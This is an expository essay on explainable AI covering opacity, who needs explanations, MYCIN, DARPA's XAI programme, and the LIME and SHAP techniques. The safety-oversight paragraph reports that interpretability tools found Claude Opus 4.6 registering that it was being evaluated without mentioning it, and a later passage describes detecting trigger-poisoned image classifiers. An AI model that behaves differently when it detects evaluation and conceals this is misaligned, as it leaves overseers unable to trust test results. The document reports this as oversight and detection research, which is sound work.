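# Explainable AI as a research programme: its aims, its origins and what a standard for good explanations would require

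## Opaque models and what explainable AI hopes to achieve

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research programme that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the engineers who build them, the staff who use them, the officials who check them and the people affected by their outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its products as methods and tools that help these people see how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme of the same name, but the field is wider than that programme. XAI is needed because people can run a modern system and measure how often it is right without knowing why it produced any particular output.

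Researchers have responded with many techniques that take a trained model and return something offered as an explanation, such as a picture with the important pixels highlighted or a sentence about what would have changed the result. How to judge whether these outputs explain anything is much less settled. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, complained that the programme had no normative framework for this. To see what such a framework would have to contain, it helps to start with what people don't know about these systems and why.

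### How a model gets its parameters

A bank may want to estimate the risk of lending money to a new applicant. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, used this case, among others, to identify who has a stake in a machine-learning system, and Zednik developed it in more detail. The bank's system takes in an applicant's income, date of birth, home address and so on, and outputs a single number for the financial risk.

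A programmer could write the rules for this by hand. In machine learning, developers instead let a training program derive them from examples, in this case the records of past applicants and whether they repaid. Many of today's systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of different numerical strengths, called weights. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the network's early scores are useless. The training program feeds in a past applicant's record, compares the network's score with whether that person repaid, and computes an error. Backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards through the layers, then finds whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. The program adjusts the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next records. After enough rounds, the scores are good and the weights are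 fixed.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write the result as ŷ = f_θ(x). Here x is the list of input features (income, age and the rest), ŷ is the model's estimate of the quantity the bank cares about, and θ is the full set of weights, the model's parameters. The developers choose the architecture, which settles the general form of f, as well as the learning algorithm and the training data. The training program sets θ, so nobody at the bank chose individual weights, such as a strength of −0.31 for the connection between two particular units.

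Giving up this control is a large part of the method's appeal, as Zednik notes, because training can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of. The training procedure itself is not secret. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), students in a first machine-learning class often have to write their own version of backpropagation. The finished network isn't secret either, because it is a mathematical function, and anyone who has the file can compute its output for any input. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that in this sense a neural network is fully transparent. But people don't know which algorithm the network carries out, meaning the steps that lead from an income and an address to a score of 0.794, because training produced those steps, not a programmer.

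*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", not knowing why a trained model gives a certain output, from "learning opacity", not knowing why training arrived at this function rather than another. Learning opacity remains even for a person with full access to the learning mechanism. A student can write backpropagation from memory and still not know why it produced a particular lender's model. XAI mostly addresses prediction opacity, though according to the paper, progress on learning opacity should help there too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, judges that the inner workings of the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots remain poorly understood.

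### What it means for a system to be opaque

Much of the philosophical literature on opacity starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person to follow. A process is opaque to a person X at a given time if at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is unknown to X at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the sort of creature X is.

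Humphreys's definition depends mostly on the phrase "epistemically relevant element", which he leaves fairly open. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step on the way from input to output. It is epistemically relevant for a person who can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

It follows that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. Humphreys compares this to a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step spelled out and another finds it too trivial to mention. In the bank, an engineer may want to know which internal variables push a score up, while the applicant wants to know whether it was the income or the address. Zednik insists that both explanations of the score are legitimate, just as one can explain a person's behaviour by neurons or by beliefs and desires, although the two explanations aren't equally useful to the same person.

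The definition also makes opacity a lack of knowledge, which is different from a lack of access. Developers usually have all of a model's parameter values, yet they are often the first to ask for explanations, so handing over those values would not be enough to remedy opacity. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem: with a good enough computer, one could track every molecule in a glass of water, but one would have only a mountain of computer tape and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

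The weights in a neural network interact nonlinearly, so nobody can tell from one weight what changing it would do. The facts that would explain an output may not be found in individual weights either. Zednik imagines that the loan system has come to sort applicants into something like character types, and that a certain combination of entries, perhaps including a past loss in a Ponzi scheme, puts an applicant in a category that roughly matches "foolhardy". Someone who knew about that category would be close to explaining the score, unlike someone who had only a printout of the weights. A network may also pick up on features that have no everyday name. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later described deep networks as representationally opaque, partly because the features they build may measure quantities that have no clear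 meaning for scientists in the field.

So publishing a model's weights puts an end to secrecy, and leaves most people exactly as puzzled as before.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved, such as poor technical skills or the nature of the human mind. This may well be right, but it matters less for judging whether an explanation has worked, because the test is still whether somebody has come to know what they did not know before. Zednik takes the impossibility in essential opacity to be practical, the result of limited time, money and computing power. If so, a good technique can reduce what is impossible to know, even if it cannot make everything knowable.

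### Avoiding opacity, or explaining afterwards

One way to avoid the opacity of a complex model is to build a simple one instead. The bank could use a short scorecard that adds and subtracts points for income, existing debts and missed payments, and a clerk could check the sum by hand. A model like this is interpretable by design, meaning that its makers keep it simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Small decision trees and linear models with few terms are the usual examples.

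The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply a technique to explain it. This gives a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that was not designed to be understood. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides the whole field into model-based and post hoc methods. Zednik describes the same division as avoiding the black box problem versus solving it.

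Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, which seems sensible for a loan scorecard. But nobody knows how to build a large language model this way, so for the systems that worry people most, post hoc techniques are often the only tools available. Simple models can also be misread. Haufe and colleagues note that advocates of simple models rarely state what a reader may conclude from them, and that the same weight can mean different things depending on how the features in the training data relate to one another, so a clerk can follow the scorecard's arithmetic and still misunderstand why an item is on it.

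### Who needs to know what

If a system is opaque to some people and not to others, an explanation has to be meant for someone in particular. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles a person can have in relation to a machine-learning system. The table applies these roles to the bank and lists the kind of knowledge Zednik thinks each one requires.

| Role | In the loan case | What this person has to know |
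|---|---|---|
| Creator | The engineers who build and maintain the system, and the firm that owns it | Which internal variables turn an applicant's data into a score, so as to be able to change them |
| Operator | The teller who types in the application | What each entry should look like, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | The back-office staff who decide on the loan | What a score of 0.794 means as a financial risk |
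| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors led to the decision |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records went into training | Which of their personal data the training set holds |
| Examiner | A financial regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system has learned to treat, say, a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |

Some of these needs are modest. For Zednik, the system is opaque even to a teller who doesn't know that a date of birth must be entered as year, month, day. This follows from the definition, though it stretches the word "opaque" a little, since a decent manual would solve the problem. Some gaps in knowledge can therefore be filled without looking inside the network.

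One person can hold several roles. The user of a route-planning app operates the app, chooses the route and then has to drive it. In other cases it is hard to tell who holds a role. One example is a doctor consulting a diagnostic system. Tomsett and colleagues could not quite agree on whether the executor is the doctor, who is responsible for the advice, or the patient, who ultimately chooses the treatment.

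People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. An applicant would like to know exactly what lowers the score. The lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system, and the firm that owns the software may not want to reveal how it works. So even with a perfect explanation technique, someone would still have to decide how much of its output each person gets to see.

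### What people want explanations for

The same person may want an explanation for different reasons on different days, so their role alone doesn't determine their purpose. Researchers have claimed at least six aims for XAI. Each becomes much clearer if we ask what the explanation should enable a person to do.

Engineers want to find and fix faults. They should end up able to identify what in the model or its data causes a fault, change it, and see the fault go away. Haufe and colleagues recall an image classifier that relied on a watermark that happened to go with the right answer. Researchers used XAI methods while identifying the problem. Such a model seems to work very well until it is given images without the watermark.

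Explainable AI is supposed to help users trust a model, but that trust should be warranted, so users need to be able to tell which outputs deserve reliance and which don't. A radiologist who learns that a cancer diagnosis was based on tissue that looks cancerous to a trained eye would probably accept it, and might dismiss one based on the edge of the image. An explanation that made the radiologist more confident in every diagnosis, right or wrong, would have failed, however satisfying it was to read.

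People affected by a decision want to contest it or to change it. An applicant contesting a refusal needs to identify a ground that a reviewer could uphold, such as an incorrect entry or discrimination. To change the outcome, the applicant needs a step they can take that would turn the refusal into an approval, and researchers call the search for such steps algorithmic recourse.

Legal compliance mainly concerns examiners, who must be able to decide whether a system breaks a rule. Some duties also fall on users. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to enable those who deploy them "to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Tomsett and colleagues add that if an auditor asks about a past decision, the explanation should be identical to the one the system would have given at the time. Guaranteeing this takes considerable resources when the model changes continuously.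 Compliance gets much attention in public debate, but the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed rarely named it as a goal.

Scientists hope that a model has picked up on something nobody knew. For example, a disease might depend on an interaction between several genes that is too complicated for ordinary statistics to reveal but that a neural network can detect. A good explanation of that network should let a biologist form a hypothesis about the disease that a new experiment could refute. This aim is demanding because the biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than the network.

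Of the aims of explainable AI, safety oversight has grown most as models have become more powerful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the AI company Anthropic now wants to look inside its systems to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, find its root causes and anticipate how training will shape later behaviour. This is urgent partly because the written reasoning of newer models reveals less of how they reach their answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together to turn another model's internal activity into text and back again. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these texts helped to reveal cases in which the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it in its output.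 An overseer needs to know this because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The overseer should then be able to act, for example by discounting the test, retraining the model or holding back the release.

### One explanation, several aims

An explanation that is good for one of these aims need not be good for the others, as the loan case shows. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score above 0.7, and an applicant gets 0.794. Suppose also that a technique correctly shows that the model would have given the applicant 0.65 with the same income and debts but an address on the other side of town.

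This explanation is fine for an applicant who only wants the loan, since moving in with a cousin would secure it. But the move may leave the applicant exactly as likely to default as before, so a bank that gave this advice to reduce defaults would be mistaken. Haufe and colleagues make this objection to recourse in general. People typically assume that a change that improves the model's output will also improve the outcome it predicts, but the technique doesn't guarantee this. Even advice that seems sensible, such as "increase your salary", needs separate evidence about what makes people repay.

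People in the other roles are no better off. An economist who wants to know why people default has learned something about the model but nothing reliable about default. An examiner has a lead, since addresses can stand in for ethnic origin, but can't yet tell whether they did so here. The engineer who has to remove the dependence on addresses still doesn't know where in the network it is.

In a bank, such a mix-up results in a bad loan. Haufe and colleagues also consider hospitals, where a model may predict a medical condition partly from its symptoms. Treating a symptom would then change the prediction but not the condition.

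### Explaining, and what is easy to mistake for it

Some of the confusion comes from using "explain" for several related achievements. Zednik lists description, prediction, intervention and understanding, and remarks that their relation to explanation remains unclear. In the loan system, the four can at least be distinguished.

A *description* records what the system does, such as the score it gave a particular applicant. Someone could collect any number of these records without learning why the system gave those scores. *Prediction* means stating the score in advance. A teller who has typed in thousands of applications may get quite good at this from having seen similar people before, yet not know what drives the score. *Intervention* means changing the system and getting the intended result. Engineers can sometimes do this by retraining on different data until the unwanted pattern disappears,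 without ever finding out what had produced it.

An *explanation* cites facts that account for the output. Good explanations often come with better predictions and more precise interventions, so researchers use both as tests. But the teller can predict and the engineer can intervene without an explanation, so success at either is evidence of an explanation but doesn't prove there is one.

*Understanding*, finally, happens in a person. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is the information a system provides about the cause of its output, from an interpretation, which is the understanding somebody gains from that information. A correct explanation can leave its reader with no understanding if it is too long or in the wrong vocabulary. It is probably more dangerous when a clear and pleasing explanation convinces its reader of something false.

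### What makes a standard normative

A *normative* standard states what an explanation ought to achieve and how to tell whether it has. It differs from an account of what researchers currently do. Even if every bank used the same technique, it would still be an open question whether the technique explained anything.

Haufe and colleagues show how easily a technique's output can be confused with the correct explanation. LIME, a popular technique that scores the features behind a single prediction, came without any definition of which features it should highlight. In effect, the important features are whichever ones LIME picks out. LIME cannot be wrong by that definition, so it hasn't passed any test of correctness.

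Zednik looks for norms in cognitive science and adapts David Marr's account of what it takes to explain a mind or a brain, though other starting points are possible. A standard for the loan applicant might require that, after reading the explanation, the applicant can name a change in their circumstances that would bring the score below the bank's limit. This can be tested by entering the changed data and checking the new score. The advice about the cousin's address would meet this narrow requirement. Anyone who thinks the advice should have failed has a different aim for the explanation, and would have to add that aim to the standard, along with a way to test for it.

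## From expert systems to the DARPA programme

Researchers were arguing about what a good explanation requires long before deep learning. In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford University began to build MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Its developers could read every rule, but its advice still turned out to be hard to explain.

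### Replaying the rules

Each of MYCIN's rules linked a few conditions to a conclusion and gave a number for the strength of the evidence. For example, if an organism was spherical and gave a negative result in a standard laboratory stain, there was strong evidence (0.8, where 1 means certainty) that it was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could settle the goal and treated their conditions as further goals. When it needed a fact that only the physician could supply, it printed a question.

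*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned this search into explanations. It stored every goal and the rules it had tried in a "history tree". In the paper's sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program goes one step up the tree and prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs already fit the rule, so if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY goes up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW goes down the tree to show what established a given fact. For the stain result, the program replies only "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

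This facility began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, part of the MYCIN group's own account of the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule as Lisp code. The group then realised that an English version would be useful to physicians.

In 1973, the year of the first journal article on MYCIN, Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that greatly influenced the MYCIN group. Gorry wanted medical programs to give reasons in terms a physician can understand, and to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them. He also wanted users to be able to look up a program's knowledge of a subject easily. Scott and colleagues added that an explanation facility should handle every relevant type of question, including why the program did *not* reach some decision, and that a novice should be able to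 use it without long training. These requirements were already norms for explanations, but they came without tests of whether a program met them.

The group's stated reasons for wanting explanations included persuading users that the conclusions were correct. This aim is risky because a good explanation of bad advice should discourage the physician from following it. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated high-quality explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey is good evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but it could not establish whether explanations would improve their decisions.

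### Why a trace did not justify the advice

The weakness of MYCIN's explanations became clear when William Clancey tried to use its rules to tutor medical students with a program called GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule mentioned neither fact. A student who knows only the rule can't judge whether treating a dangerous infection is worth the risk to a child's teeth.

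The trace also gave no good reason for the order of the questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order its developers had entered them, so often the only reason one question came before another was its rule's number. The order of the conditions within a rule could reflect real medical strategy, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether bacteria caused it, but the program didn't record the physician's reason for that order.

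Swartout reached a similar diagnosis at MIT in 1981, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. Translating a program's code or trace into English can show what the program did but not why that was reasonable, because the programmer needs this knowledge only while writing the program and it never gets into the code. Swartout's proposed remedy, XPLAIN, used explicit medical facts and principles to generate a program that adjusts doses of the heart drug digitalis. It kept a record of the derivation so that a user could ask for the reasons behind each step.

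This remedy works only if somebody knows why the rules are correct. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later gave up the idea that a justification objectively documents why a rule is correct. A justification is better seen as a rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve the rule.

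Users could be sure that MYCIN's explanations described its actual reasoning, because the rules it printed were the rules it had run. This was a great advantage over today's explanations. Researchers now call this property faithfulness, and it is very hard to achieve for a neural network. The tetracycline rule shows that a faithful explanation can still leave out what its reader most needs to know.

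### A name from a training game

Surveys of the field usually trace the name "explainable AI" to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). They did not claim to have coined the name, which they used, with the abbreviation XAI, for one component of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to command a light infantry company.

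The player gave orders to platoons, and the software broke these down into tasks for about 120 simulated soldiers, so the link between an order and an individual soldier's behaviour was often hard to see. After the mission the player could replay the action, click on a soldier and choose a question from a menu, such as what the platoon's mission was or how far it had got. The program answered by filling in a ready-made sentence with details from its log.

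Van Lent and colleagues took MYCIN as one of their models and ran into the same limit. Their system could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter of a building before assaulting it, because the task descriptions gave the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units, but the developers removed these explanations, partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Finding these faults would have been useful to an engineer, but it was embarrassing in a classroom for officers. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, it didn't test the explanations separately, so nobody knew whether they helped. The same research group later developed a similar tool, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes work to connect it to an automated tutor.

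### What revived the subject

In the 2010s, deep learning became the best method for recognising images and speech, and soon for many other tasks. A deep network has no list of readable rules, so developers could not offer even MYCIN's kind of explanation, which was to print the rules behind an output.

European law added to the pressure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016 and effective from May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that only a recital, an introductory passage without binding force, mentions an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, the binding articles give people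 a right only to general information about how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that the articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that information is hardly meaningful if the person can't use it to exercise their rights. The dispute made explanation a practical concern for companies years before there was much case law on the question.

Companies also had two new tools for scoring input features, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both are free to download and work with almost any model. An engineer could now produce something called an explanation with a few lines of code, without deciding what it was for.

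### The DARPA programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define its target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an alert. David Gunning, the programme's manager, told TechTalks that DARPA had chosen lay users over machine-learning experts (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019).

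Gunning's (2016) briefing for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists the questions such a user would ask. The first is "Why did you do that?" Others concern the alternatives the system rejected, when it succeeds or fails, and how to correct its errors. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands dealt mostly with the first. "When can I trust you?" is much harder to answer, because the answer depends on how the system performs across many cases, which an account of one decision doesn't show.

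Eleven teams developed systems, and the briefing had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. Each system had to combine a model with an interface that presented the explanations. DARPA expected the teams to follow three broad strategies:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns more understandable features or generates explanations itself. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify calling an object a bicycle.
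- *Interpretable models* have a structure that people can follow. The University of Texas at Dallas built on models that combine logic with probability and let users correct them.
- *Model induction* treats a finished model as a black box and experiments on it to infer a simpler, approximate model.

The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system picked out items of interest from large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst had to decide which ones to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out missions in a simulator, for example by flying a drone, and an operator had to decide which future missions to give it.

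A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was a member, some four decades after the work on MYCIN. In the team's account, an explanation revises the user's mental model of how the system works. A better model should help the user do the task and replace blind trust or mistrust with a sense of when to rely on the system.

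DARPA originally wanted more from this team. In its 2016 briefing, it asked for a computational model of explanation that would predict how good and how effective an explanation was, and Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still scheduled delivery of the software. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 included only a theoretical model. Working software that made such predictions would have come close to a standard for explanations, and DARPA seems to have lowered this goal within two years of starting.

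### How DARPA measured success

Gunning and Aha insist that no automatic score can replace experiments with users. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, worked with the psychologists on a framework with five measures of an explanation's effectiveness.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria drawn from research on explanation |
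| Satisfaction | How complete, useful and accurate the user finds it |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job that the system supports |
| Trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to |

Keeping these separate is sensible, because a user can be satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to predict what the system will do. The earlier briefing also offered "extra credit" if users could identify and correct the system's errors.

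The evaluation had four conditions. People did a task with a system that explained every decision, with the same system giving partial explanations, with the same system giving none, and with a state-of-the-art system not built to be explainable. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations. The last condition tests whether making the system explainable has made it worse at its job.

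The framework was less useful for comparing techniques. In the first phase each team chose its own test problem. DARPA had planned common problems for the second phase, but in 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems, and no longer mentioned a common set. If one team explains answers about photographs and another explains moves in a strategy game, a difference in their results may come from the task.

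### What the user studies found

By July 2021 the programme's studies had involved 12,700 participants, according to slides by Matt Turek, who co-wrote DARPA's published retrospective on it. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek draws several lessons from this work in *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. This is the least impressive result, since it concerns satisfaction, not performance. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, so a study that uses an easy task may miss a real benefit. More explanation isn't always better, because reading it takes mental effort, which could make users perform worse.

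Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is probably the most encouraging finding, because a user who can spot errors has a basis for deciding when to trust the system. Turek also reports that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. The advice made the driving safer too, so at least some of the extra trust was probably warranted. The measures can change over time, so results from a single session may be misleading.

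The slides omit the size of most of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much the programme achieved for ordinary users. Some individual projects are easier to assess. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing the radiologist similar images from its training data. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's output better than the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm, because relying on their own diagnosis wouldn't have produced that gap.

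Carnegie Mellon University's team worked on image classifiers that an attacker had "poisoned" so that a hidden trigger in an image caused a wrong answer. Their tool helped a person guess the trigger and test the guess on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better at this than automated systems did alone. Because the explanation led to a prediction that could fail, this result is much stronger evidence that the explanation helped than a user's approval would be.

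### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA designed the programme around a supposed tension between accuracy and explainability, and aimed to develop methods that improve on this trade-off. Gunning and Aha illustrate the tension with a chart in which deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable method, while decision trees are the least accurate and most explainable. They call the chart "notional", so it shows an expectation rather than measurements.

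The expectation is reasonable for images, sound and language. A deep network learns its own features from raw pixels, and nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a cat. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) call the trade-off "specious" in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, but they grant that deep learning lets people quickly build image classifiers that outperform the older methods.

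The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 2019. Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as age, income or number of previous convictions. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose formula is a trade secret. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

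Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This seems plausible to me for tables of loan records, but it only shows that a simple model probably exists, and somebody still has to find it. Rudin acknowledges that this can take hard computation and considerable expertise in the subject, so a bank may have to do more work to get a simple model even if it loses no accuracy.

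The second half of Rudin's argument is that a simple post hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong about the model somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. Rudin concludes that developers should use interpretable models from the start for decisions about bail or medical treatment. This argument is strong against simplified copies of a model but weaker against explanations that answer only a narrow question, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. Such an answer can be exactly right without reproducing the whole model.

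DARPA's own results also count against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Turek describes Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team that uses algorithms developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as it did in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. So research on explanation can make a model more accurate. But the classifier was still a deep network, so these results don't show that a model simple enough for a person to follow would have done as well.

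The evidence favours Rudin on loan scorecards and the chart on recognising birds. A general verdict would need a measure of explainability, and the chart's explainability axis has no units. Gunning and Aha say the way to get such a measure is to test explanations on the people who use them, but DARPA drew the chart before its teams had run any of those tests.

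## How the main techniques produce an explanation

A neural network has no readable rules to print as an explanation, so a technique for explaining it has to compute one. Some techniques only run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs. Others also use the activity inside the network.

Many techniques produce feature attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Haufe and colleagues distinguish global scores, which describe the model as a whole, from local scores, which describe its response to one input. For example, income may matter a lot in a loan model overall but hardly at all for an applicant whose debts alone push the predicted risk close to its maximum. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation all give local scores, but "contributed" means something different for each.

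### LIME: a simple copy of the model around one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, so it needs no access to the model's weights. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain the result for one post, LIME goes through five steps:

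1. It describes the post as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent. For a photograph it uses patches of similar pixels, which it can grey out.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
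5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of words.

The linear model g is chosen to minimise the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy and z′ is the list of words still present in it. The user sees a handful of words with positive or negative weights. These are meant to show that, for similar posts, the classifier's output rises and falls roughly with the total weight of the words present. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only this local fidelity, so a word with a large weight here may have no effect on the output for another post.

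The newsgroup classifier labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This gives a developer a good reason to clean up the data.

LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the units from step 1. Patches of an image can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure this misfit on the altered copies and report it. Choosing the width σ is harder, because a wider neighbourhood can give different weights and nothing in the model determines which width is right.

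### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other techniques all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus a score for each feature. They set three conditions for the scores. Together with the starting value, the scores must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. The Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players, are the only scores that meet all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

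Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt to estimate an applicant's risk. Its estimate is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known and 0.794 with both known. Together, the two features raise the estimate by 0.494, which the calculation divides between them.

If income comes first, it raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.20, and debt then adds 0.294. If debt comes first, it adds 0.10 and income adds 0.394. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

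- Income: (0.20 + 0.394) / 2 = 0.297
- Debt: (0.294 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.197

These sum to 0.494, as the first condition requires. Averaging matters here because each feature adds more when the other is already known.

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's estimate when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each new feature, so 20 features already give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. It uses weights that make the fit yield Shapley values, with most weight on sets that contain very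 few or nearly all of the features.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The invented example assumed the numbers 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40. But the loan model can't run without a value for debt, so the software has to fill one in to get a result for "income alone". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to do this.

A *marginal* fill-in draws debts from all applicants, whatever their income, and averages the model's outputs. A *conditional* fill-in draws debts only from applicants with the same income as this one. A *fixed reference* always inserts the same value, such as the debt of one chosen applicant. In the table, which continues the invented example, people with low incomes tend to have high debts, this applicant has both, and the reference applicant has a good income and little debt.

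| Fill-in | Neither known | Income alone | Debt alone | Both | Income's score | Debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.794 | 0.297 | 0.197 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.794 | 0.222 | 0.272 |
| Fixed reference | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.794 | 0.437 | 0.187 |

With the conditional fill-in, debt scores higher than income, though the model and the applicant are the same. High debt now also suggests low income, so knowing only the debt raises the estimate to 0.60. With the fixed reference, the scores account for a larger gap because the applicant is now compared with one low-risk person instead of the average applicant.

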